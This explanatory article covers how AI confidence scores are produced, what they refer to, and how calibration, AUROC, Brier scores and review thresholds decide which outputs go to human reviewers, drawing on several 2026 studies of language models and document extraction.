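# Whether confidence scores can signal that an AI output is wrong, and what they cannot tell a reviewer

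## What is a confidence score, and what does 0.9 mean?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that an AI system attaches to an output. People read it as the estimated chance that the output is correct. For example, a program that extracts data from invoices might return a total of 1,250.00 with a score of 0.95. Similar scores accompany answers from large language models (systems such as GPT-5 that generate text), automatic grades for student work, and matches between photographs of faces.

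Organisations mostly use confidence scores to decide which outputs to check. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that an organisation without a score has two options. It can let the system act on every output, mistakes included, or it can send every output to a reviewer, who checks it before anyone uses it, which limits the work to the reviewers' pace. With a score, the organisation can set a review threshold. The system then accepts outputs at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a help page for a service that reads business documents, suggests this use where accuracy is critical. It also interprets the score as most people do, so that a prediction with a score of 0.95 is likely correct 19 times out of 20.

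A confidence score of 0.9 sometimes means that outputs with that score are right nine times in ten, but often it doesn't. Developers use at least six quite different calculations to produce a score between 0 and 1, and most of them don't guarantee that accuracy.

### How systems produce the number

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, such as "invoice", "credit note" or "receipt". It produces one raw value per label. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each raw value and divides each result by their sum. Raw values of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the largest of these serves as the confidence score. The division makes the three numbers add up to 1, as probabilities do, whatever the raw values are. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes this top softmax value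 as an imperfect baseline for spotting misclassified examples.

A language model has no fixed list of answers. It writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The usual way to get one number for a whole answer is to average the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens it chose, and then undo the logarithm:

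$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th. Suppose a model writes 1,250.00 as four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99. The formula gives 0.87. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.58, which is the model's probability for that exact string. Developers prefer the average because the product shrinks with every extra token, so long answers would score lower than short ones. But three high-probability tokens can raise the average enough to hide a doubtful one, and in an invoice total the doubtful token may be the digit that matters.

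Both figures also concern the wording of the output, given the model's input text. If a scanner has turned a smudged 3 into an 8, the model can copy the 8 with a probability close to 1. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) raises this problem in document extraction, where unreadable source material and ambiguous layouts cause many errors. Its method therefore combines several signals, including image quality and the agreement between two differently built extraction calls.

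The choice of tokens to average matters a good deal. Alves and Vermeersch had their model return a short answer and a longer explanation in a data format that added punctuation. When they averaged over only the tokens of the short answer, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 80% of the time (this measure is the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%). When they averaged over everything the model had written, the figure fell to 64%, because four-fifths of the tokens were punctuation and explanation. Some providers also withhold token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, had to leave this method out for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro because token probabilities were not available for either model at the time of testing.

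Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues told their models to grade a student's answer and add a confidence from 1 to 10, which they converted with $(c-1)/9$. A 10 becomes 1.00 and a 9 becomes 0.89, so no reply can produce 0.9. Alves and Vermeersch instead added a field to the output format and described it to the model as the probability that its answer was correct. In both cases, the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its output, without a separate calculation. Across 10,705 answers, Alves and Vermeersch's model wrote only eight different values.

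A related method, which practitioners call LLM-as-judge, asks a second model, or the same model in a fresh call, to score the answer. In the version that Alves and Vermeersch tested, the judge received the passage, the question and the answer, then wrote a reason of at most 300 characters followed by a probability. The reason came first so that the probability would depend on it. Goh and Mueller, who work at Cleanlab, the company behind the method they propose, make five calls to a checking model and average the results. Some calls ask for a score for the whole output and some for a score per field. Another type asks the model to list the fields that look wrong and then score the whole output. The software then gives every listed field 0.1 and every other field 0.9, which are constants that the developers picked. Goh and Mueller call their final number a trustworthiness score, partly because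 they aim to detect errors and people associate "confidence" with calibration.

A developer can also compute a confidence score by running the same request several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and taking the share of runs that agree with the most common answer. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) does this with five runs per document in a test on invoices and order forms. Five runs can give a score of 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.9. In the yes-or-no grading decisions of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 89.5% of the outputs were unanimous and so scored 1.0. The score measures how repeatable an answer is, and five runs take five times the computation of one.

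Counting identical strings breaks down when the answer is a phrase. Asked for the payment terms on an invoice, a model might answer "30 days", "thirty days", "net 30", "within 30 days" and "60 days" in five runs. No two strings match, although four of them agree. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the simplest version is

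$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

With groups of 0.8 and 0.2, this gives 0.50. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give 1.61. Higher values signal more doubt, the opposite of a confidence score, and the maximum depends on the number of runs. Someone has to convert the value before it can be read as a probability.

The last method looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, it builds a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, from which it computes the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as input and predicts whether the answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch took the hidden state at the final token of the answer, 2,304 numbers in the model they used, rescaled each number, and fitted

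$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the rescaled numbers, and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from training on about 75,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong. The probe has 2,305 adjustable values in total, which is tiny next to the two billion or so of the language model. It does need access to the hidden states, and companies that sell a model as an online service generally keep those to themselves. For such models the two researchers trained a similar predictor on the text of the question, the source passage and the answer. (Their employer, a consultancy called Egen AI, paid for the study, and all its results come from that one small model.)

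### Numbers labelled "confidence" that measure likeness

Products also use "confidence" for quantities that nobody computed as a chance of being right. In face matching, for example, Microsoft's *VerificationResultOutput interface* lists a "confidence" property that holds the similarity of two faces, and by default the service declares a match at 0.5. That score does not mean a 50% chance that the match is right. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* gives a theoretical false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for a threshold of 0.5, and 1 in a billion for 0.9. These rates describe how often two different people would pass as one. They do not directly give the chance that a given match is right, because the share of wrong matches also depends on how many pairs of different people the system compares.

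Match scores in document work can look even more like probabilities. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) works through the scoring of a total of €1,234.56 taken from a claim document. The software runs four checks and adds up their weights:

| Check | Weight |
|---|---|
| The figure appears word for word in the source text | 0.30 |
| The figure stands directly after the label "Total Due:" | 0.40 |
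| The figure is a well-formed amount of money | 0.15 |
| The figure lies in the plausible range for such documents | 0.15 |

All four checks succeed, so the "confidence" is 1.00. If the label had been missing, the most heavily weighted check would have failed and the score would have been 0.60. Both scores are sums of weights chosen by the system's designers, not frequencies. Even a score of 1.00 doesn't guarantee the right total, because a document with two sections that each end in "Total Due:" could pass every check with the wrong one.

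Scores of this kind may still be useful. If someone checks a few hundred outputs by hand and finds that 97% of those with a match score of 1.00 are right, then a score of 1.00 means roughly a 97% chance of being right for that sort of document. That meaning comes from the hand check, whatever the data field is called.

### What the number refers to

A probability is always the probability of some event, and "the output is correct" can refer to several different events. An invoice contains characters, words, fields such as the date and the total, table rows, and the document as a whole, and a system may score any of these. Microsoft's document service returns separate scores for words, fields, table cells, rows and tables. According to its help page, a correct cell can have a high score while its row has a low one, because other cells in the row may be wrong. For custom-trained models, the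 page describes the field score as confidence in the value's position on the page, with a separate score for the transcription of each word. (Starting with a November 2024 API version, the field score also takes the word scores into account.) Another score, for the document type, measures how closely the document resembles those in the training set. A reviewer who uses the wrong score may see high confidence that the system looked in the right place, but learn nothing about whether it read the digits correctly.

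In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper with no data of its own, Lonkar (2026) argues that a confidence score needs to be checked at the level at which people use it. A system may read every character of an amount correctly and still put the amount in the debit column when it belongs under credit. High scores for the characters are not evidence that the column is right. Lonkar counts a financial fact as correct only if its value, unit, period, sign and owner are all correct, and a score for the value covers only one of these five.

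The gap between fields and documents is easy to calculate. Take a document with 20 fields, each with a 0.99 chance of being right, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance that the whole document is right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$$

so about 18 documents in every 100 contain at least one error, although every score on every one of them reads 0.99. With 0.95 per field, only 36% of the documents would be fully correct. To get 99% of documents fully correct, each field would need about 0.9995, or one error in 2,000 fields.

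Real errors are often not independent, since a bad scan can spoil several fields at once. For 20 fields at 0.99, the share of fully correct documents could be anywhere from 0.80, if no document has more than one error, to 0.99, if every document with an error has all 20 fields wrong. Goh and Mueller measured both field and document accuracy. On financial news texts with seven fields, GPT-5 got 94.9% of fields and 70.0% of whole documents right, close to the 69% predicted by assuming independence. On texts with 56 categories of personal information, it got 97.9% of fields and 46.0% of documents right, against a prediction of 30%, so errors did bunch together there. On insurance claims with four fields, it got 30.0% of documents right, below the predicted 35%, which can happen when some fields are much harder than others. In all three cases, the share of correct documents was far below the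 share of correct fields, and a person who approves whole documents needs the document figure.

This has consequences for workflows that look at fields one by one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a set-up for its text-extraction service in which a document goes to a person if the score of any form field falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the 20-field document above would pass every time, and 18% of such documents would still contain an error. (According to AWS's *HumanLoopConfig*, the review service behind that set-up went into maintenance mode in July 2026 and takes no new customers, but the any-field rule is easy to program elsewhere.)

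The same problem arises with free text, where it is harder to tell what a score covers. A paragraph from a language model may make five claims, and a single score for the paragraph could apply to all five or only to the main one. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the program marked only the short answer, so the probe's score does not measure whether the longer explanation beneath it is true.

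The meaning of a confidence score also depends on the rule for marking answers correct. Their program counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or overlapped with one closely enough, and most of the test questions had more than one acceptable reference. By that rule, 81% of the answers were correct. With only one reference per question, the figure dropped to 74%, although the answers and their confidence scores were the same. For an invoice total, someone also has to decide whether "1.250,00 EUR" and "1250.00" count as the same answer.

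### Calibration

Once the event is fixed, one can compare the scores with what happened. A score is calibrated if it agrees with the frequency of correct outputs: of all outputs with a score of 0.9, about 90% are correct, of those with 0.6 about 60%, and so on for every value in use. In symbols, with $S$ for the score and $Y$ equal to 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every score } s$$

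Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that this condition concerns only averages at each reported value. It describes a collection of outputs, so a single invoice total, which is either right or wrong, cannot confirm or refute a score of 0.95.

The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one takes a set of outputs that someone has marked right or wrong and sorts them by score into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin one takes the gap between the share of correct outputs and the average score. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

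$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of outputs in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ their number, $n$ the number of all outputs, acc the share correct and conf the average score. Zero is perfect.

A made-up batch of invoices shows how this works, and it will serve for the rest of the discussion. A system has extracted the total from each of 1,000 invoices. It gave 800 of the totals a score of 0.95 and the other 200 a score of 0.60. The score refers to one event, that the extracted total is the amount due on the invoice. The scores are, by stipulation, perfectly calibrated:

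| Score | Invoice totals | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |

The base rate, the share of all outputs in the batch that are correct, is 0.88. The ECE is zero because each bin's share of correct totals equals its score. Even with an ideal system, the counts in a real batch would vary around these values. If errors were independent, anywhere from about 28 to 52 wrong totals among the 800 would be unremarkable.

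Now suppose 720 of the 800 had been marked correct, and 130 of the 200. The first group's accuracy would be 0.90 against a score of 0.95, and the second group's would be 0.65 against 0.60. Both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. The ECE doesn't show whether a group's accuracy is above or below its score. Here the first group is less accurate than its score and the second is more accurate, but only the first lets through more errors than planned.

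Lonkar warns that ECE depends on how the bins are drawn and can hide problems in subgroups. Both problems occur if one bin holds 100 outputs scored 0.91, of which 96 are right, and 100 outputs scored 0.99, of which 94 are right. The average score and the share correct are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero, even though the higher-scored outputs are wrong more often. A low ECE is also easy to get. A system that scored all of the 1,000 invoices 0.88 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would give a reviewer no reason to open one invoice before another.

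Raw scores often don't match the share of outputs that are correct, and they can be too low or too high. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports an average field score of 0.781 on a set of account statements where nearly every extracted value was right. The paper interprets the gap as deliberate caution in the product's design. The language models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used as graders were overconfident. They graded only about 70 to 78% of the answers correctly, but 86% of their stated and token-based scores were above 0.8.

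Anyone with a set of marked outputs can repair much of this. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two constants $a$ and $b$ so that

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} + b\right)$$

matches the marked outcomes as closely as possible. In effect it shifts and stretches the scale. The probe of Alves and Vermeersch started with an ECE of 0.22, because its training had given correct answers less weight than wrong ones and so pushed its scores too low, and rescaling brought the ECE down to 0.006. With a positive $a$ the order of the outputs stays as it was. So one can buy calibration afterwards for the price of some marking, and a 0.9 that has gone through this step on similar documents has a much better claim to mean nine in ten than a 0.9 fresh from the model.

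### Accepting or reviewing

If the scores are calibrated, we can calculate how many errors a review threshold will let through. With a threshold of 0.90 for the 1,000 invoices, the system accepts the 800 totals scored 0.95, so coverage, the share of outputs accepted without review, is 80%. A reviewer gets the 200 totals scored 0.60 and will find that two in five are wrong. One in twenty of the accepted totals is also wrong, and because nobody checks them, those 40 errors go into the payment run. Each error counts once, whether the total is off by a cent or by a factor of ten.

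Organisations usually decide what error rate they can tolerate among accepted outputs, then look for the threshold that accepts the most outputs without exceeding it. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) states the task this way for each field. For the invoice batch, the system can accept everything if the limit is 12%, and the 800 if the limit is 5%. If the limit is 3%, it can accept nothing, because even the most accurate group the score can separate out is wrong 5% of the time. One practical objection to a model that only ever writes eight different scores is that it leaves fewer places to set a threshold.

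The error rate at each threshold has to be measured on outputs that someone has already marked right or wrong, and a threshold can fit chance features of that sample. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* therefore uses a search procedure that guarantees, at a chosen level of certainty, that the error rate among accepted fields stays within the limit. Lonkar recommends the simpler safeguard of choosing the threshold on one set of marked outputs and testing it once on another. When Alves and Vermeersch ran this kind of check on their scores, the probe held up, but one of the predictors that read only text, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached 94.2% on answers it had not seen. It would have let through nearly twice as many errors as the organisation had agreed to.

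## How well do scores separate wrong outputs from right ones?

Confidence scores usually help distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. In the invoice batch, a reviewer who checks the 200 totals scored 0.60 will find 80 of the 120 errors. That is more than three times the 24 or so they would find by checking 200 invoices at random, since 12% of all the totals are wrong. The score doesn't help the reviewer find the other 40 errors, because 760 correct totals have the same score.

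Discrimination is the name for this ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones, and the AUROC is its usual measure. For the invoices we can work it out by counting pairs, with ties counting half. Pairing each of the 880 correct totals with each of the 120 wrong ones gives 105,600 pairs:

- In 760 × 80 = 60,800 pairs, the correct total has the higher score.
- In 760 × 40 + 120 × 80 = 40,000 pairs, the two scores are equal.
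- In 120 × 40 = 4,800 pairs, the wrong total has the higher score.

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{60{,}800 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 40{,}000}{105{,}600} \approx 0.77$$

More than a third of the pairs are ties because the system produces only two scores. If finer scores ordered every tied pair correctly, the AUROC would rise to 0.95. A system with few distinct scores may therefore rank outputs much less accurately than it could with finer ones.

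The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would still be 0.77 if the scores of 0.95 and 0.60 were 0.51 and 0.50 instead. Reviewers can therefore use it to compare a rating from 1 to 10 with a token probability, but a high AUROC is no evidence of calibration. For example, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 reached an AUROC of 0.811 on one set of medical questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.331. Its scores ranked answers fairly well but were far too high.

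### Calibration is the cheaper half

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared gap between the score and what happened, where a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A correct total scored 0.95 adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the sum, and a wrong one adds $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. The whole invoice batch comes to 0.086, which is hard to interpret as it stands. In 1973 A. H. Murphy, writing in a meteorology journal, split the Brier score into three parts, and Alves and Vermeersch use his split to compare confidence scores:

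$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\bar{y}\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the base rate, and the bins $B_m$ are those of the ECE. The split is exact if all outputs in a bin have the same score, as they do here. Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. It uses the squares of the gaps, where the ECE uses their absolute values. Resolution measures how far each bin's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy, so it is higher when the score sorts outputs into good and bad groups. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, not on the scores.

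The invoice example assumes perfect calibration, so reliability is zero. Uncertainty is $0.88 \times 0.12 = 0.1056$. Resolution is $0.8 \times 0.07^2 + 0.2 \times 0.28^2 = 0.0196$, and $0 - 0.0196 + 0.1056$ gives 0.086 again. A score that separated right from wrong perfectly would have a resolution equal to the uncertainty, so these scores remove about 19% of the uncertainty.

A constant score of 0.88 for every invoice also has a reliability of zero. But all the invoices fall into one group, whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy, so resolution is zero too. The AUROC is 0.5, and the Brier score is 0.1056. The ECE is zero for both this useless score and the two-score system because it doesn't measure resolution.

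Scores that separate outputs well but are poorly calibrated can be corrected. If the two-score system had given 0.99 to the first group and 0.90 to the second, reliability would be 0.0193, which almost exactly cancels the resolution, and the Brier score would be 0.105, about as bad as the constant's. But the scores would still rank the two groups in the same order, so anyone with enough marked outputs could restore the original scores by mapping 0.99 back to 0.95 and 0.90 back to 0.60.

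Platt scaling does not improve resolution, because it preserves the order of the scores. A wrong total that scored higher than a correct one still does afterwards, and two outputs with equal scores get equal new scores. Separating such outputs requires new information about them, such as the image quality of the scan or a second extraction.

Temperature scaling, another common method, is an exception. It divides the raw values of all the possible answers by a constant before softmax turns them into probabilities. The result depends on the runners-up as well as the top answer, so two outputs can occasionally swap places in the ranking, but the effect is usually minor. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions with an average token-based confidence of 0.97, but only 53% were correct. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16,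 while the AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference well within sampling error.

### Trading coverage against errors

Discrimination determines how much an organisation must check to reach a given error rate. Selective prediction means accepting some outputs and withholding others. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases accepted, and risk, the average loss on those cases. If every error counts as a loss of 1, risk is the error rate among accepted outputs. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible score threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

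On the invoice batch, risk is 12% at full coverage and 5% at 80% coverage. Between those points, a reviewer opens an average of 2.5 invoices per error found. The remaining 800 invoices all have the same score, so any further ones to review can only be picked at random. Finding each error then takes 20 reviews on average, and the risk stays at 5%. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises these results, and lower values are better. It is 0.058 for the two-score system and 0.12 for the constant score. A perfect ranking would reach 0.008, because it would accept all 880 correct totals before any wrong ones.

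Sarkar and colleagues also show that a score can work well for choosing between captions of one image but poorly for deciding which captions to accept across many images. They tested the similarity between an image and its model-generated caption, as computed by a separate model. Accepting or rejecting captions by a fixed threshold requires a similarity of, say, 0.3 to mean the same thing for every image, and it didn't. When they measured similarities between video frames and their correct labels, the scores varied much more for some classes than for others. With a fixed threshold, the raw similarity was a relatively weak guide to which captions to withhold.

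### Eight scores on one small model

The experiment by Alves and Vermeersch gives the most detailed comparison of scores from different sources. Their model, Google's Gemma 2, got 81% of the 10,705 test questions right. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer stands in a passage supplied with the question. The rest came from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are popular misconceptions. They then scored the answers in eight ways:

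| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE before rescaling | Resolution | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Three predictors trained on text only | 0.80 | 0.23–0.30 | 0.056–0.06 | 73.1–75.2% | 9.0–22.7% |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya, a ready-made decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
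| The same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Self-stated score | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Laya is a System One model, a recent type that takes a question in ordinary language but returns a choice or a probability instead of writing text. Here it received the passage, the question and the answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct.

An organisation that picked a method by ECE would pick one of the three worst at separating wrong outputs from right ones. The self-stated scores had an ECE of 0.07 because they clustered near the overall accuracy, much like the constant 0.88 in the invoice example, and their AUROC was close to guessing. The probe's ECE was three times as high, but it ranked outputs best. Before rescaling, its Brier score was 0.16, the same as a constant score would get, because its reliability penalty of 0.07 offset its resolution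 of 0.064. After Platt scaling, which required marking some outputs as right or wrong, every method had an ECE of at most 0.02, but the difference in ranking remained. The probe's Brier score fell to 0.09, while that of the self-stated scores stayed at 0.15.

Methods with the same AUROC can differ in coverage. The average token probability and the three text predictors all have an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranges from 9.0% to 22.7%. Laya's coverage drops from 57.3% to 0.2% when the target rises from 90% to 95%. The AUROC averages over all pairs of outputs, including pairs in the middle and at the bottom of the scale, whereas coverage at a strict target depends on the outputs near the top. With most methods, too many of the highest-scoring answers were wrong. An organisation with a strict target should therefore measure coverage at that target and treat the AUROC as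 a first indication. The judge's scores took only 13 distinct values, so they offered few possible thresholds, as did the self-stated score.

At the 95% target, the probe accepted 62.1% of the answers and left the other 38% for a reviewer. Of those left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. The accepted answers still contained errors amounting to about 3% of all answers, so checking 38% of the output would catch roughly 84% of the errors. The best text predictor could meet the same target, but it would send 77% of the answers to review, and only 24% of those would be wrong.

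Some of the probe's lead comes from its training on marked answers to the same kinds of question, which the judge, Laya and the self-stated score did not have. The text predictors were given the same text as the judge and trained on the same marks as the probe, and they scored 0.80, halfway between the judge's 0.72 and the probe's 0.88. Training on marked answers and access to the hidden state therefore seem to contribute about equally, but this division is rough because the predictors also used a different model to turn the text into numbers.

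The result is statistically solid but narrow. Alves and Vermeersch refitted the probe 100 times with different random seeds, and its AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. But the result comes from one small model, compressed to save memory, and nearly all the questions ask for a phrase from a supplied passage. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers, where the model had to rely on what it had learned in training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and the judge 0.66, with intervals too wide to show which was better. The judge and the self-stated score came from the same 2-billion-parameter model, so their poor results reflect that model's ability to assess its own answers. A larger model might do much better. The probe may have learned quirks of the marking program, such as a tendency to reject certain phrasings, as well as signs of correctness. Its practical advantage also shrank considerably on other question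 sets.

### Why other comparisons come out differently

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they recommend asking the model for its confidence. They had seven language models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, decide whether students' answers met the criteria of a marking scheme. Self-reported confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement between five runs and 0.235 for token probabilities. It did better than the other two measures for both small and large models on all three sets of student answers.

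The two studies conflict much less when compared on the same measure. "Best" in the grading study refers to calibration before any rescaling, and self-reported confidence also did well on that measure in Alves and Vermeersch's test. On ranking, self-reported confidence in the grading study averaged between 0.57 and 0.64 across the six combinations of dataset and model size, close to Alves and Vermeersch's 0.57. Among the large models, token probabilities ranked better than self-reported confidence on two of the three datasets (0.644 against 0.612 and 0.657 against 0.639). An advantage in raw ECE matters little if someone is going to mark a sample and rescale the scores anyway.

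The paper describes the 0.668 of its best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, as strong discrimination, which seems generous given that the invoice system gets 0.77 with just two scores. In the grading study, the best runs could accept only about 11 to 20% of decisions without review at an error limit of 5%. Agreement between runs had the worst coverage. Nearly nine out of ten decisions were unanimous, so even the strictest threshold accepts almost everything, including errors, and at an error limit of 10% this method's average coverage was below 1% on every dataset.

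The AUROC of token probabilities differs between the studies, at 0.80 for phrases copied from a passage and 0.56 to 0.66 for grading. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. When a model copies a phrase, the probability is split among several candidate phrases, and a nearly even split tends to produce both a low score and an error. A grading decision is a single yes or no. The model can assign a high probability to the decision that follows from its reading of the marking scheme and still disagree with the teacher, in which case the token probabilities don't reveal the disagreement. Teachers also make marking mistakes, each of which makes a right decision look wrong or a wrong one look right. If these mistakes are unrelated to the score, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

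The same task can also give different results with different systems. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Laya and a commercial competitor, Jev, on decisions about social media posts. Both systems return a choice and a separate confidence value. The table gives the results when the software accepts all choices with a confidence of at least 0.8:

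| Test | System | Correct overall | AUROC | Coverage at 0.8 | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, community rules | Jev | 65.1% | 0.70 | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Reddit comments, community rules | Laya | 36.7% | 0.59 | 2.0% | 49.6% |
| Facebook hate-speech policies | Jev | 51.0% | 0.75 | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| Facebook hate-speech policies | Laya | 22.0% | 0.57 | 5.2% | 27.9% |
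| Bluesky posts, safe or unsafe | Jev | 86.7% | 0.82 | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Bluesky posts, safe or unsafe | Laya | 66.0% | 0.56 | 19.2% | 63.4% |

On the Bluesky posts, Jev's threshold cut the error rate from 13.3% to 5.7% while keeping seven in ten posts out of the review queue. Laya's threshold raised the error rate slightly, because the choices Laya was most confident about were right less often than its choices overall. Jev's AUROC varied from 0.63 to 0.82 across six tests, and even where its ranking was useful, a confidence of 0.8 did not reliably mean an 80% chance of being right.

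A Brier score means little without the base rate, because its uncertainty term depends on how often the model is right. In the Facebook rows, Laya's confidence had a slightly better Brier score than Jev's (0.214 against 0.223), but it did worse than a constant score would have, while Jev's did better. Laya was right only 22% of the time, so a constant score of 0.22 would have achieved $0.22 \times 0.78 = 0.172$. Jev was right about half the time, so its constant would have achieved 0.250. Across the comparisons that Mazzoni and Failla report, Laya's confidence did worse than a constant in all four of its comparisons, and Jev's did better in three of six.

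Laya had reached an AUROC of 0.74 in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, where it judged whether another model's answer matched a passage. In the moderation task, it instead rated its own choice among rules that it often applied wrongly. A product's AUROC on one task is therefore weak evidence of its AUROC on another. Mazzoni and Failla tested only two systems, and they caution against attributing the difference to architecture alone.

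### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from small or specialised systems. The 2026 evidence on large commercial models mainly concerns stated confidence, and the AUROCs range from chance level to above 0.9.

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five older-generation models by asking them to answer questions about tables and state their confidence. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812. Its average confidence was 89%, compared with 95% or more for most of the others, which left more room for its scores to vary between answers. Asking the model in a second call whether its answer was true helped other models but lowered Gemini's AUROC to 0.507, close to chance. The paper advises against using either score to decide which answers to withhold in high-stakes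 work.

How well confidence scores separate wrong answers from right ones also depends on when the model gives them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) collected stated confidence from Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after it solved mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.500 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards, each give or take about 0.09. The gain was modest for factual recall. A possible explanation is that working through a problem reveals difficulties that the question doesn't show, while recalling a fact involves few steps that could reveal any. The result is also relevant to systems that use a quick confidence estimate to decide which model should handle a request, because that estimate comes before the work.

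Some of the strongest models still give most of their answers scores near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of 123 answers in one test condition a confidence between 90 and 100, and 81% of those were right. Four of the five answers below 90 were wrong, so a low score was a strong warning. But a reviewer who checked only those five would have missed 22 of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely on the same test.

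Other tests show newer models improving. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models available in June 2026 with those available in July. Most of the June models were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points, while the confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, a July model, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The best Brier score fell from 0.098 to 0.070. Higher accuracy may explain part of that fall, since it lowers the uncertainty term even if the confidence scores are no more informative. But the paper's measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong calls also rose, from 7.8 points for the best June model to between 8.5 and 12.4 for three of the July models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private test of stated confidence, found that larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but that newer models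 were not always better calibrated. Its best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident but still separated right from wrong answers clearly.

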